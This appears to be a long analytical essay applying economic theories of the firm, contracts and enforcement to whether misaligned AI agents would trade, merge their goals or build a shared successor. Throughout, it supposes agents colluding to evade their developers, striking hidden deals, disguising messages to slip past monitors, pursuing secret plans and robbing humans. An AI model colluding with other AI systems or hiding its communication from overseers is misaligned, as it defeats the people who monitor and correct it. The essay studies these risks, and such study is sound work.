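Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, give a different reason for keeping control in one place. AI makes it cheaper to assemble work from many suppliers, which should break firms up. But they expect an organisation to keep the evidence, review and final approval to itself when it has to answer for a result it cannot easily check. For example, it might buy document processing from outside but keep control of audit approval. Misaligned agents would have no regulator to satisfy, but they would still have to check each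 other's work, and A would have reason to keep any task whose results it could not check.

All these arguments concern common control. The café managers in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model keep their own interests no matter who owns the cafés, so the model gives no reason to expect goals to merge.

### A reward is an incomplete contract

Merging goals makes ownership irrelevant only if the agents can specify what their successor should want. Developers already face this problem when they train an AI by reinforcement learning, which requires them to give it a reward, a numerical score that it learns to maximise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), compared a badly specified reward to an incomplete contract and argued that both have similar causes. People leave out contract terms that would cost too much to enforce, and developers leave out goals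 that they don't know how to turn into a workable reward. Contracts and rewards are also incomplete because some of the relevant information arrives only later.

A complete contract with an AI would need a correct reward for every possible input and output. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) calls this infeasible, because real situations are too varied to list and human values are hard to express as a score. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) describes consequences such as unintended side effects and systems that score well without doing what their developers wanted.

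The comparison is limited because an employment contract only pays for certain behaviour from someone who already has goals, while a reward helps to form the AI's goals. Where a gap in the contract may lead to poor work, a gap in the reward may give the AI goals the developer did not intend.

### The successor's alignment problem

A and B would face the same problem as their developers. A weighted sum of their two utility functions would be a complete contract only if they could build a successor that applies it correctly in situations they never considered. Suppose one agent wants paperclips, and the successor discovers how to make them too small to see. If neither agent considered whether these count, inspecting the successor's program may not reveal how it will treat them.

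The agents may not have stable goals to hand over. Hadfield and Koh cite research that casts doubt on whether the language models of the time had stable preferences. If A's answers depend on how someone words the question, no single function will fit them all.

But A and B would have advantages over human developers. They might understand AI training much better, and they could run thousands of tests on copies of themselves. A copy of A could also answer detailed questions about A's goals far faster than a person could.

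According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, people can deal with gaps in a contract by planning to renegotiate once they know more, or by leaving the gaps to a third party, such as a judge, who will have better information later. A and B could do something similar by keeping copies of themselves for the successor to consult. But each copy would have a reason to exaggerate how much its original cares about each new question, so they would be bargaining again, which the merger was supposed to end. A judge would avoid this only if both agents trusted its goals, and building such a judge raises the same specification problem.

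The risk the agents would accept depends on how many investments they expect to make together. Suppose λ is 0, negotiating and building the successor costs 50, and everything the agents own is worth 5,000 to them. Merging goals saves 125 compared with common control, for a gain of 75. The agents would then be worse off merging if the chance that the successor wants something worthless to both were more than 1.5 percent. If they expect to make ten such pairs of investments, merging saves 1,250, for a gain of 1,200, and they could accept a risk of up to 24 percent. This risk is therefore most serious for agents that expect a short partnership, although a small error in the successor's goals would do them less harm than a complete failure.

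Agents that stay separate may still face this risk. If A plans to replace itself with a more capable version, it has to pass on its goals to that version anyway, so only the extra difficulty of combining those goals with B's counts against a merger.

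## Exchange without courts

A contract between A and B is worth little unless something makes them keep it. People can sue a partner who cheats, provided they know who the partner is, can show who owned what, and can find property for a court to seize. Hadfield and Koh point out that governments had to build the systems that make this possible. In the fourth century BC the Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its subjects, partly to tax them. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or use the courts to enforce a contract. Companies today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts.

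### Open deals and hidden ones

A misaligned agent can use much of this system for deals that look legitimate. If it orders computing power through its company's account, the company can sue a supplier that fails to deliver. Agents have no legal standing, but they could ask people to act for them. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) notes that several websites already offer human helpers to AI agents.

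Suppose agent A promises agent B chips in return for help evading A's developer. If A breaks the promise, B can't sue without revealing the plan. The agents could disguise the payment as an ordinary invoice, but a court would enforce only what the invoice states.

| Institution | In a deal the agent can show people | In a deal it must hide |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Its company or a hired person can sue | Suing would reveal the deal |
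| Legal identity | It acts under its company's name | It uses a pseudonym, which it can abandon |
| Property records | They name its company as the owner | They still name the company, so they prove nothing about the agent's claim |
| Reputation | Customers can read its public history | It depends on what its partners remember and tell each other |

Even open deals lack some of this support. Legislators could require every agent to have a registered person or company that answers for it. But Hadfield and Koh note that the law seldom holds people liable for acts they could not foresee or control, and users are giving agents increasingly general instructions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a harm.

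*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes software that would check each of an agent's acts against the rules and contracts that bind the agent before it could carry them out. The software would also record each act against a registered legal person, even if a temporary sub-agent did the work and then ceased to exist. Systems like this could lower the transaction costs of open trade between agents, but an agent with something to hide would have to stay outside them.

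### Promises that enforce themselves

Agents outside the legal system can still rely on a relational contract, an informal agreement that each side keeps because it values future dealings more than a single act of cheating. Suppose trade is worth g per period to each agent, and each gives the next period a weight of δ, between 0 and 1, compared with the present one. An agent that cheats gains something now but loses the trade from the next period onwards. That loss is

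δg + δ²g + δ³g + … = δg/(1 − δ),

so the trade survives if the one-off gain from cheating is no larger than this. With g = 10 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 90.

This assumes that an honest relationship would last forever. If it has a 30 percent chance of ending each period anyway, the effective weight on the next period falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the limit falls to about 17. A chance to gain 50 by cheating would now break the agreement, though it would not have broken the original one. A gain of 50 is enough to break the agreement once the chance of an ending exceeds about 7 percent per period.

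Misaligned agents may well face such odds, since developers replace their models often and could shut down an agent they catch. A known replacement date is even worse for cooperation, because neither agent has a reason to keep its promise in the last period. Neither then loses anything by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An agent could avoid this problem if its replacement shared its goals and honoured its agreements.

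An agent that expects to overtake its partner also has less reason to be honest. If A will soon be able to make its own chips, it loses little by cheating B shortly before then. B can foresee this and may stop trusting A well in advance.

Speed helps mostly by making cheating less profitable. If B checks A's payments once a year, A can withhold a year's worth before B notices, but only a month's worth if B checks monthly. The value of future trade barely changes, from about 90 with yearly checks to about 94 with monthly checks.

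Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, showed that the strength of an informal agreement also depends on what the parties can do after it breaks down. Suppose two agents that stop trusting each other can still trade for immediate payment, which is worth 6 a period to each. The informal agreement then adds only 4, and the limit falls from 90 to 36. Better spot markets can therefore weaken informal promises.

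Their main result is that ownership changes the temptation to cheat. Suppose a good batch of chips is worth 100 to A and a poor one 60, while either would sell for 40 elsewhere. To encourage good work, A promises B 40 more for a good batch than for a poor one. If A owns the plant, it already owns the chips and can refuse to pay the extra 40, so the whole amount depends on trust. If B owns the plant, A has to buy the chips. With equal bargaining power, A would pay 70 for a good batch and 50 for a poor one even without a promise, so only the other 20 depends on trust. If the agreement is worth 4 a period to the pair and δ is 0.9, trust can support at most 36, so the promise holds if B owns the plant but not if A does.

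Fluctuating prices can reverse this. Suppose every batch is worth 100 to A, but the outside price swings between 20 and 80, and the agents have agreed on a fixed price. If B owns the plant, fresh bargaining would set the price at 60 when the outside price is 20 and at 90 when it is 80. A is therefore tempted to break the agreement when the outside price is low, and B when it is high, and their temptations add up to at least 30. If A owns the plant, B has no chips to sell elsewhere, so neither agent is tempted by the outside price. Common control may therefore make informal promises easier or harder to keep, depending on where the temptation comes from.

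### Reputation, collateral and third parties

An agent that deals with many partners also has a reputation to lose. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, modelled an agent that can steal what its customers have entrusted to it and start again under a new name. With the rates they use in their simulations, the agent could steal 70 of every 100 entrusted to it or earn a fee of 6 each period. At δ = 0.9, the fees are worth 60 in total. A better reputation then makes theft more tempting, because it attracts more money to steal. At δ = 0.95, the fees are worth 120, and a better reputation makes the agent more careful. (These comparisons apply when reputations change slowly.)

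Collateral can change the result. Suppose the agent has to put up 20 for every 100 it handles and loses it by stealing, and that tying up the 20 costs it 0.4 a period. Theft then gains it only 50, while honest work at δ = 0.9 is worth 56, so a better reputation favours honesty again.

Developers are already building such tools on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single party controls. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries of agents' identities and reputations, and ERC-8183, under which a client deposits a payment in escrow and an evaluator decides whether the work is good enough for the payment to be released. Neither standard necessarily ties an agent to a verified person or company. A misaligned agent could therefore use them without a court, though anyone could see its payments on the ledger.

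For a hidden deal, A and B would need a third party, C, to hold the collateral. Suppose each could gain 60 by cheating, and the limit is 17 because the relationship may soon end. Each would then have to deposit at least 43. But C could keep the deposits. If C is as likely to disappear as A and B, it would need fees of about 25 a period to make returning even one deposit worthwhile, which is more than the 20 a period that A and B gain from trading. If C were likely to last, with δ = 0.9, fees of about 5 would be enough. Short-lived agents therefore need a longer-lived third party, and a misaligned one may be hard to find.

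Agents could also warn others about cheats, but agents might erase or falsify the records of their own conduct. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Pei in which such manipulation always destroys cooperation among long-lived players, while players with moderately long lives can sometimes sustain it. The prospect of a long future gives two agents who remember each other's conduct a reason to keep their promises, but it may not be enough when enforcement depends on records they can alter.

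Agents that can read each other's source code can also enforce deals in a way people cannot, by making their behaviour depend on that code. For example, A could run a program that cooperates only if B runs an identical one. If B changed its program to cheat, A's program would stop cooperating, so even a single deal could be safe. This works only if B runs the code it shows, and checking that may take the same mutual supervision as jointly building a successor.

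### The war and the lottery

Dai used an example about war to show why enforcement matters. Suppose both sides know that A would defeat B with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. If the result could be enforced, they could roll a ten-sided die instead, with A taking over B on nine of the faces. Each side would have the same chance of winning as in a war and would save $1 trillion.

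But if A loses the roll, it can attack anyway with a 90% chance of winning, which raises B's overall chance of being taken over from 0.9 to 0.99. Attacking is worthwhile for A if it values victory at more than about $1.1 trillion. B can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight at once, while it still has a one-in-ten chance of winning.

B could instead surrender if A compensates it for that one-in-ten chance. But once A controls everything B had, it can take back the compensation too.

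A peaceful merger under common control has the same weakness. Suppose B hands over its chip plant for a promised 10 a year. Before the handover, B could respond to a missed payment by withholding chips. Afterwards it can withhold only its own work, so A has a reason to keep paying only while that work is worth more than 10 a year to A. If A learns to run the plant alone, the payments stop. Demanding the whole sum in advance would protect B only if it could keep the money somewhere A can't reach. A merger of goals avoids this problem because B's compensation is its weight in the successor's goals. As long as the agents have built the successor correctly, no one is left who would gain by withholding that compensation.

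*Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative essay, suggests that AIs could supply the enforcement that rivals have lacked. Powers that are unsure who would win a war could then give up their military strength in return for a share of the gains from peace. The essay's expected outcome is a singleton that holds all the military power. If so, a strong enough enforcer might concentrate power as much as a merger would, even though the parties kept their separate goals.

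### Would the AIs' own laws protect people?

The economist Robin Hanson (2009) argued in *Prefer Law To Values* that people should care more about whether AIs obey the law than about what AIs want. He compared this to choosing a country to live in, where newcomers care more about good products, low prices and protection from theft and violence than about the locals' answers to surveys about values. While AIs are not much more capable than people, both sides can gain by trading under a law they both accept. Later, people may have few skills to offer and live on their savings, as retirees do. They could still live well if the AIs respected property rights, which Hanson thought likely if the AIs used the same law among themselves.

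In a follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explained why AIs might not exclude people from that law's protection. An AI that helps to rob one group has to worry that it will be robbed next. A group with many ties to the rest of society would hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim. Hanson saw no more reason for law-abiding AIs to exterminate people than for people today to exterminate retirees.

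Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge would not need such a law, so trying to preserve human laws for the AI era would probably be futile. Dai also objected that a comfortable retirement for humanity could still waste most of the universe's potential.

Dai's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on merging, because agents that enforce their bargains through collateral or shared source code could also do without human law. But merging would remove the protection that Hanson described. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* observes that law protects the weak only while a majority, weighted by power, remains committed to it. Among five equally powerful AIs, three would have to agree before they could rob people, and each might fear becoming the next victim. If those three had merged their goals, the merged AI would hold a majority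 by itself and would have no partners to fear.

Even AIs that stayed separate might not obey the law. Kolt doubts that threats such as confiscation or deletion would deter AI agents, since their motives may differ from people's and companies'. People might also be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are. And if agents helped write and enforce the law, they could relax the rules that apply to them. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for agents that are still roughly as capable as people and find private enforcement expensive.

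### Taxing trades but not transfers

Human rules can also affect whether agents merge. The sales tax that Coase discussed favours larger firms because it does not apply to transfers within a firm. Quotas and price controls have a similar effect if they exempt what a firm produces for its own use.

Monitoring might act like such a tax, although this is an inference from Coase's remark, not an experimental finding. Suppose developers read the messages that pass between AI systems but ignore activity inside each system. Agents that trade secretly then have to disguise every message. If trade costs A and B 12 a year and a merger costs the equivalent of 15, they will trade. If disguising their messages adds 5 a year, trade will cost 17 and they will merge. If monitoring also covered activity inside each system, and so added 5 to both costs, trade would still be cheaper.

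Agents also have to exchange messages to arrange a merger, so monitors could catch them before they complete it. But they risk detection only while they negotiate, whereas agents that trade risk it with every exchange. If monitors detect one exchange in ten, the agents have a 73 percent chance of completing three exchanges unnoticed, but only a 12 percent chance of completing twenty. Agents that expect a long partnership would then have more reason to merge early.

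## Why integration has costs, and which of them AI agents would escape

Human firms incur costs after a merger as well as the cost of arranging it. Whether AI agents would also incur these continuing costs depends on how they merge.

### What keeps firms from growing

Coase expected organising to become more expensive as a firm grows, partly because managers run short of attention. A manager with more activities to direct may also make more mistakes about where people and machines are most useful. Good managers may demand higher pay from a large firm, because many would rather run a small business of their own. He thought organising costs and mistakes would increase most when a firm's activities are far apart, unlike each other and exposed to changing prices. A hotel company, for example, can add a second hotel across the street more easily than a vineyard abroad.

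Firms also lose information as it passes up to the top. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* describes an experiment by the psychologist F. C. Bartlett in which eighteen people drew an owl in turn, each copying the previous person's drawing. The last drawing was recognisably a cat. Reports that pass through many managers can change in the same way. Suppose each manager can supervise ten people, and each level passes on 90 percent of what matters. With 1,000 workers a firm needs three levels, and its head learns about 73 percent of what matters. With a million workers it needs six, and the figure falls to 53 percent. The local knowledge that Hayek described may never reach even the first manager. A laundry worker, for instance, may hear that a machine is about to fail without being able to explain how they can tell.

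Employees also have less reason than owners to look for savings, because they keep little of what their ideas save. In 1983, for example, Eastman Kodak paid its staff $3.6 million for suggestions, less than a quarter of the $16 million it thought those suggestions had saved.

When a boss has the power to decide, people try to influence the decisions. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in their chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), called the resulting losses influence costs. These include the effort people put into lobbying, the bad decisions it leads to, and the cost of whatever the firm does to discourage it. A firm that promotes by seniority, for instance, gives its staff less reason to flatter the boss but may promote the wrong people. Milgrom and Roberts regarded bargaining between independent parties as the crucial cost of using markets, so on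 their account a merger replaces bargaining costs with influence costs.

Lobbying can use up most of what people are lobbying for. Suppose several divisions compete for a budget worth 100 to whichever gets it, and each division's chance of winning equals its share of total lobbying spending. If each spends the amount that maximises its own expected gain, two divisions will spend 25 each, or 50 in total, and ten will spend 9 each, or 90 in total. The firm gains nothing from the lobbying if every division would have used the budget equally well.

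### Why a firm cannot simply copy the market

It seems a firm could avoid these costs by letting the businesses it took over run themselves and stepping in only when doing so raised total profit. If it could do this, it would never be too large. Its head would not need to hear about everything, so the information lost between levels would matter less. Williamson called this policy selective intervention and asked why firms do not follow it.

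His answer was that it depends on promises that nobody has enough reason to keep. Suppose the hotel buys the laundry. It promises the laundry's manager that she will keep the laundry's profits, that it will interfere only when this raises joint profit, and that it will report and share the gains honestly. The manager promises to look after the machines, which now belong to the hotel. But the hotel controls the accounts, so it can charge the laundry more for overheads or credit it with a lower price for each clean sheet. The manager can skip maintenance, collect the extra profit and leave before the machines break.

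Suppose the manager could save €20,000 a year through extra work that she would do for no less than €12,000. As an independent owner, she would keep the whole saving and gain €8,000. If she expects the hotel to take half the saving through its accounts after a merger, she would lose €2,000 by doing the work, so she doesn't do it. Even if the merger improves coordination by €5,000 a year, the two sides together are €3,000 worse off because they lose the €8,000 gain. The hotel could avoid quarrels over profits by paying her a salary and inspecting the machines, but it would have to pay for the inspections and she would have little reason to save money.

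Managers also interfere too much when they act in good faith. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* describes managers who sincerely overrate their ability to handle complicated problems. It adds that firms forgive failure more readily than markets do. A hotel can drop an outside baker after one bad delivery, but its own baker will expect an inquiry and a second chance. Divisions also trade favours and may keep buying from each other when an outside supplier would be cheaper.

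Williamson acknowledged that evidence of the problem was thin, partly because firms dislike admitting administrative failures. Nicolai Foss's *More on Selective Intervention* describes Oticon, a hearing-aid maker that struggled to sustain a very flat organisation because of this problem. A newer study by Foss and colleagues, which surveyed 528 units of a European financial company across 13 countries, points the other way. Units carried out headquarters' strategies better where staff thought headquarters intervened often, perhaps because frequent intervention made its priorities clear. However, units that carry out strategies better don't necessarily earn more, and the study could not show how the units would have done as independent companies.

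In *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, Peter Klein (2010) prefers a different explanation for the limits of firms. It comes from the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who argued that planners cannot calculate sensibly without market prices. On this view, a firm that made everything itself would have no outside prices to use in judging whether its own laundry was worth keeping.

### Which costs each kind of merger removes

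Under common control, B works for A but keeps its own goals, so most of the costs that integration has among humans remain. B might not dislike work as many people do, and Hadfield and Koh suggest that developers could design agents that don't shirk. But a misaligned B has other uses for the chips it handles, and it will exaggerate its needs when A divides up resources. It also has no more reason to believe A's promises of restraint than the laundry manager has to believe the hotel's. A could reduce these costs by reading B's records or by testing copies of B, which no employer can do with staff.

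If A and B merge their goals, they no longer need the promises. Suppose their successor runs the data centre and the chip plant as separate divisions that both maximise the same weighted sum. Neither division gains by shifting profits to itself or by neglecting the other's machines. When they divide a budget, both will favour the division that can use it best, and spending on lobbying falls from 50 to 0. The successor could then follow Williamson's policy of selective intervention, so his main reason for expecting firms to stop growing would no longer apply.

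Even a central planner with exactly the right goals can intervene badly if it overestimates its own understanding. A more capable planner would judge better, but the divisions it directed would probably be more complicated too.

Many copies of A would avoid the same costs, unless each copy wanted a high score for itself. Ten thousand copies competing for the budget of 100 would spend a total of 99.99 on the contest.

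| Cost of integration | Common control | Merger of goals | Many copies of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentives and broken promises | Stays | Vanishes if the successor is sound | Vanishes if the copies want the same outcome |
| Lobbying | Stays, though A can inspect B | Vanishes on the same condition | Vanishes on the same condition |
| Mistaken interference | Shrinks if A has better judgement than human managers | Shrinks | Shrinks |
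| Limited attention at the top | Shrinks, because A can run more copies of itself | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Local knowledge that does not reach the top | Stays where B gains by withholding it | Shrinks | Shrinks |

### The case for one giant organisation

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, could let companies grow much larger. Many industries favour large companies, for instance because they spread their fixed costs over more sales, but companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Dai attributes much of this cost to differences in values. A company whose AI workers all shared its chief executive's values would avoid that part of the cost. Unlike the 2008 proposal, this argument works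 for AIs without explicit utility functions, because copies can share a goal that nobody has written down.

One of the gains Dai listed comes from mergers between monopolies. Suppose A is the only maker of a chip that costs 20 to produce, and B is the only seller of computers that use it. B has no other costs, and the number of computers that customers buy is 120 minus the price. If each sets its own price, A charges B 70 per chip and B charges customers 95. They sell 25 computers and earn 1,875 between them. A merged system would charge customers 70, sell 50 computers and earn 2,500. A and B could earn as much without merging if A sold chips at 20 each and charged B a fixed fee, but they would have to agree on the fee, and B has reason to understate its profits.

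A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made much the same argument in the book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom added that an AI whose parts have no preferences of their own could pursue a secret plan for a long time, since it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. This would matter a good deal to a misaligned AI.

Dai also recalled a paper by Carl Shulman about emulations, which are software copies of human minds. Shulman described "superorganisms", groups of emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the whole. If economies doubled within weeks, a country that allowed such groups could soon overpower countries that banned them. Dai thought AI copies could form even larger groups. A group of emulations can either copy the best person for each task, which mixes values, or copy one person for every task, who will not be the best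 at all of them. Dai expected an AI could specialise its copies and probably keep their goals the same.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes such a company in *What fully automated firms will look like*, a sketch he gives a 25 percent chance of being roughly right. Copies of an AI chief executive replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, so the same judgement guides every product. A central version absorbs what the copies learn and sends out new ones. The company can also copy whole teams that work well together. Patel asks why it would ever pay another firm's markup when it could copy the workers it needs.

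Hadfield and Koh distinguish growth within an industry from growth into new ones. A firm's cost per unit could fall as it made more of the same product if its agents' work produced training data that improved all of them. The firm could enter other industries if its agents' skills carried over and AI made it cheaper to run different activities together. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to divide them. As organising costs fall and similar capabilities become valuable in different markets, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

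A much cruder example shows how a small change in costs can have such a large effect. Ten firms have one capability each. Each pair of capabilities held by one firm adds 2 in value but costs 3 to organise, so no merger is profitable. If the cost per pair falls to 1.9, every merger is profitable. All ten firms should then combine, because they gain 0.1 on each of the 45 pairs, or 4.5 in total. The change would be more gradual if some pairs were worth more than others. If misaligned agents faced similar costs, years of trading at arm's length would be poor evidence that they would stay separate.

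### Costs that shared goals do not remove

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found Dai's argument compelling but replied that copies with the same goals still know different things, and that sharing what they know has a cost. Shah's own trouble in large companies had been that their plans were too large and complex for an employee to understand easily, not that he disagreed with their aims.

Dai answered with Robin Hanson's idea that each division could work like a separate company while a chief executive looked for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. This is selective intervention again, and shared goals would make it believable. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer compete with other firms, so the company would lose a test of how well each one worked. Dai replied that the company could keep separate accounts and close a division that lost money. Shah pointed out that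 this would not help if the division had become the only supplier of its kind.

By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting interests are the larger cost. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had remarked that coordination can be poor even when values match perfectly. Dai also cited, as a cautionary tale, the many intellectuals who had once expected on theoretical grounds that central planning would outperform markets.

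Patel has a related doubt about a single giant firm. Drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, he argues that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which companies get from profits and losses. Without it, a firm's plans may drift from what works. An AI that owned everything would have no customers to lose and no competitors to compare itself with. If it wanted only paperclips, it could measure its success by counting them, but it would have to work out without market prices whether another mine or another power station would yield more.

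Copying an agent also copies its mistakes. Hadfield and Koh warn that errors by copies of the same agent may be correlated and so fail to cancel out. Suppose each reviewer of a chip design misses a certain flaw 10 percent of the time. Three reviewers whose errors are independent will all miss it one time in a thousand, while three copies with identical blind spots will all miss it one time in ten. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, which erased about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and which automated trading probably made worse. A and B would reduce this risk if they merged their goals but kept their separate designs, because they would probably share fewer blind spots than copies of A would.

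Specialised copies may not keep the goals they started with, either. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a language model to put security flaws into the code it wrote. The model then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, which it had not done before the training. Training for one narrow task had changed its behaviour in areas unrelated to code.

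A's own misalignment would show that training can produce unintended goals, and A could have the same trouble with any specialists it trained. If one specialist in a thousand developed goals of its own, a workforce of ten thousand would include about ten such specialists, and A would have to check all ten thousand to find them. It could use exact copies instead, but these might do specialised work less well, so A would face much the same choice between skill and loyalty as a group of emulations. Shah similarly argued that AI services trained separately for different tasks would probably have conflicts of interest with each other.

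### One mind or a division of labour

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, doubts that one model will do all the work. Running a model costs money, and its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, is finite. He argues that most innovations come from cooperation and competition among many people rather than from a lone genius, though he agrees that smarter agents help. He expects much of the remaining improvement to come from organising models better. Once many agents work together, it matters what their rules reward, what they may say to each other and how they resolve conflicts.

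*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* (2025) replies that economists mistake a human limitation for a truth about intelligence. People collaborate because nobody can hold all knowledge in one head or copy someone else's skills. AIs could pass on what they learn as easily as copying a file, so they might have no use for prices, contracts or property. The essay says economists should ask why AIs would remain separate enough to need trade. It notes that a few general models were the best at nearly every task, and argues that new general models soon match whatever advantage a specialised model has.

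Some readers objected that a model can be the best at every task without being able to do them all at once. Each job requires its own context, such as a company's internal documents and a client's wishes. One agent can copy its context to another only until the other's context window is full, and training the second agent on that context may damage its existing knowledge. A defender of the essay answered that a summary is usually enough, and that most jobs require little context, since people become competent at them within six months to three years.

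Other readers questioned whether AIs could share skills so easily. One compared it to reusing software, where copying the code is easy but making it work inside another program is hard, and the code may do harm. An agent that accepts weights from another must also be sure that the result will still serve its own goals. Another reader doubted the title, suspecting that something like trade goes on between parts of the brain. Specialisation also has costs. *Orchestrating Intelligence*, a newsletter article by Eric Drexler, favours many specialised models but acknowledges that the cost of coordinating them has undercut their value.

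Krier's argument gives a good reason to expect AI agents to divide labour, but not to expect them to have separate goals. A thousand agents could each have their own context and still work toward the same goal. The essay is right that such agents would have little need for contracts, but only as long as they continue to share that goal. A merged system would therefore have to weigh the benefits of specialisation against the cost of checking that its specialists still share its goals.

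Even after A and B merged their goals, then, their successor would face make-or-buy decisions. Suppose it needs an expert in the lenses used to make chips. An exact copy of the successor could do the work for 20 a year. A specialised copy could do it for 12, but checking its goals would cost another 5. An independent agent, C, would charge 12, and dealing with C would cost another 7. The specialised copy is cheapest at 17. If the checks cost 9 instead, the specialised copy would cost 21, and the successor would buy from C at 19. It would have no reason to absorb C unless doing so cost less than the 7 a year it spends dealing with C.

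## What changes when communication costs almost nothing

AI agents can exchange more text in a minute than two managers could read in a week. This should make it easier for them to trade, because finding partners, asking about prices and agreeing on terms all require messages. It should also make a merged system easier to run, because reports and instructions are messages too.

Coase wrote in the main text of his article that the telephone and the telegraph tend to enlarge firms, because they lower the cost of directing work at a distance. In a footnote he added that most inventions also change the cost of using the market. If the telephone cuts that cost more than it cuts the cost of organising, firms shrink.

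### How free messages can reverse the choice

Each arrangement has communication costs and other costs. When A and B trade, the other costs come mainly from enforcing their bargains, including losses from hold-up. When B works under A's control, they are mainly agency costs.

Suppose A wants both chips and software from B. A can order the chips with a few short messages, but has difficulty making sure that B delivers sound ones. If A ran the chip plant itself, it would need constant reports from the factory floor, but B would have little chance to cheat. A needs a long exchange to explain what software it wants, but can test the program before paying. If B wrote the software under A's control, short instructions would be enough, but A would have to watch how B spent its time.

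| Arrangement | Communication | Everything else | Total | Total if messages are free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A buys the chips | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| A controls the chip plant | 50 | 15 | 65 | 15 |
| A buys the software | 50 | 15 | 65 | 15 |
| A controls the programming | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

At first, A should buy its chips, which costs 60, because controlling the chip plant would cost 65. It should control the programming. If messages become free, A should instead control the chip plant, which now costs 15 compared with 40 for buying chips, and it should buy its software. Both choices reverse once communication costs have fallen by more than a sixth.

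In the table, all messages become cheaper at the same rate. Suppose instead that a public standard makes messages between separate agents free but doesn't make reports from the chip plant any cheaper. Buying the chips would then cost 40 and controlling the plant would still cost 65, so A would go on buying. This is the situation in Coase's footnote.

Once all messages are free, the choice between trade and common control depends on whether enforcing a bargain with B costs more than supervising B. A merger of goals would have to cost less than 15 a year to beat the cheaper of the two in either case. Fast communication therefore favours whichever arrangement has the lowest other costs, which isn't necessarily a merger.

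### A free message can be false

Dai counted deals lost to hidden information among the costs of trading. Easier communication doesn't solve this problem, because although B can tell A what a batch of chips costs to make, it can send a false figure just as easily as a true one, and overstating the cost gets it a better price.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite worked out in 1983 how much two parties must lose for this reason. Suppose the chips are worth between 0 and 100 to A and cost B between 0 and 100 to make, with every figure equally likely, and each agent knows only its own figure. A trade is worthwhile whenever A's value exceeds B's cost, which happens half the time. The possible gain averages 100/6, or about 16.7, over all their meetings, including those where no trade is worthwhile.

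In one simple procedure, A names an offer and B names an asking price at the same time. If the offer is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. A has a reason to offer less than the chips are worth to it, because a lower offer reduces the price if the deal still goes through. In the best-known equilibrium, A offers two-thirds of its value plus 8.3, and B asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 25. If the chips are worth 60 to A and cost B 40, A offers 48.3 and B asks for 51.7, so the deal fails and they miss a joint gain of 20.

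With these strategies they trade only if A's value exceeds B's cost by at least 25. The average gain is then

100 × 9/64 ≈ 14.1,

or about 84 percent of what was possible. They miss 44 percent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the ones with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better on average if both agents are free to walk away and nobody subsidises them. Their proof covers every exchange of messages, however long, and every mediator that can neither check the agents' claims nor force them to trade. A clever AI mediator would face the same limit.

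The limit disappears if a trade is certain to be worthwhile. If A's value lies between 100 and 200 and B's cost between 0 and 100, they can always trade at 100 without telling each other anything. The limit also disappears if A can inspect B's accounts and trust what it finds.

Agents can also do better if they commit before they learn their own figures. Economists have devised rules that then secure every worthwhile trade by making each agent pay for the effect its report is likely to have on the other. But if A and B divide the expected gain equally under such a rule, each will want to withdraw about 41 percent of the time once it learns its figure. The saving therefore again depends on enforcing the agreement.

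A and B miss out on about 2.6 in gains each time they meet to trade, so a merger of goals that costs 60 would break even after about 23 meetings. In practice, A might lose less by trading, because it would notice if B claimed a high cost every time. A and B could also exaggerate in the same way when they bargain over the weights in a merger.

### Wheat, meat and airline tickets

Earlier inventions also made communication much cheaper. In 1830 a traveller normally took about two weeks to get from New York to New Orleans, and news travelled no faster. By 1851, seven years after the first American telegraph line opened, wires connected the whole country east of the Mississippi.

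*The Telegraph's Effect on Nineteenth Century Markets and Firms* (Yates, 1986) found that the telegraph helped to create both national markets and large integrated firms. Whether a national market or large firms grew in a given industry depended largely on what the industry sold. Wheat is useful to many buyers, and a standard grade describes it in a word or two, so traders could buy and sell it by telegraph on national exchanges. Fresh meat had to travel from the Midwest to eastern cities in refrigerated railway cars before it spoiled, so the meatpackers Swift and Armour took over their own distribution and used the telegraph to direct it.

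Yates explains the difference by asset specificity and by how much information a buyer needs about the product. Language models could make a complicated product much easier to describe, which would favour markets, but they would do less to reduce asset specificity. If only one buyer can use a chip, A and B still depend on each other, however well they can describe the chip.

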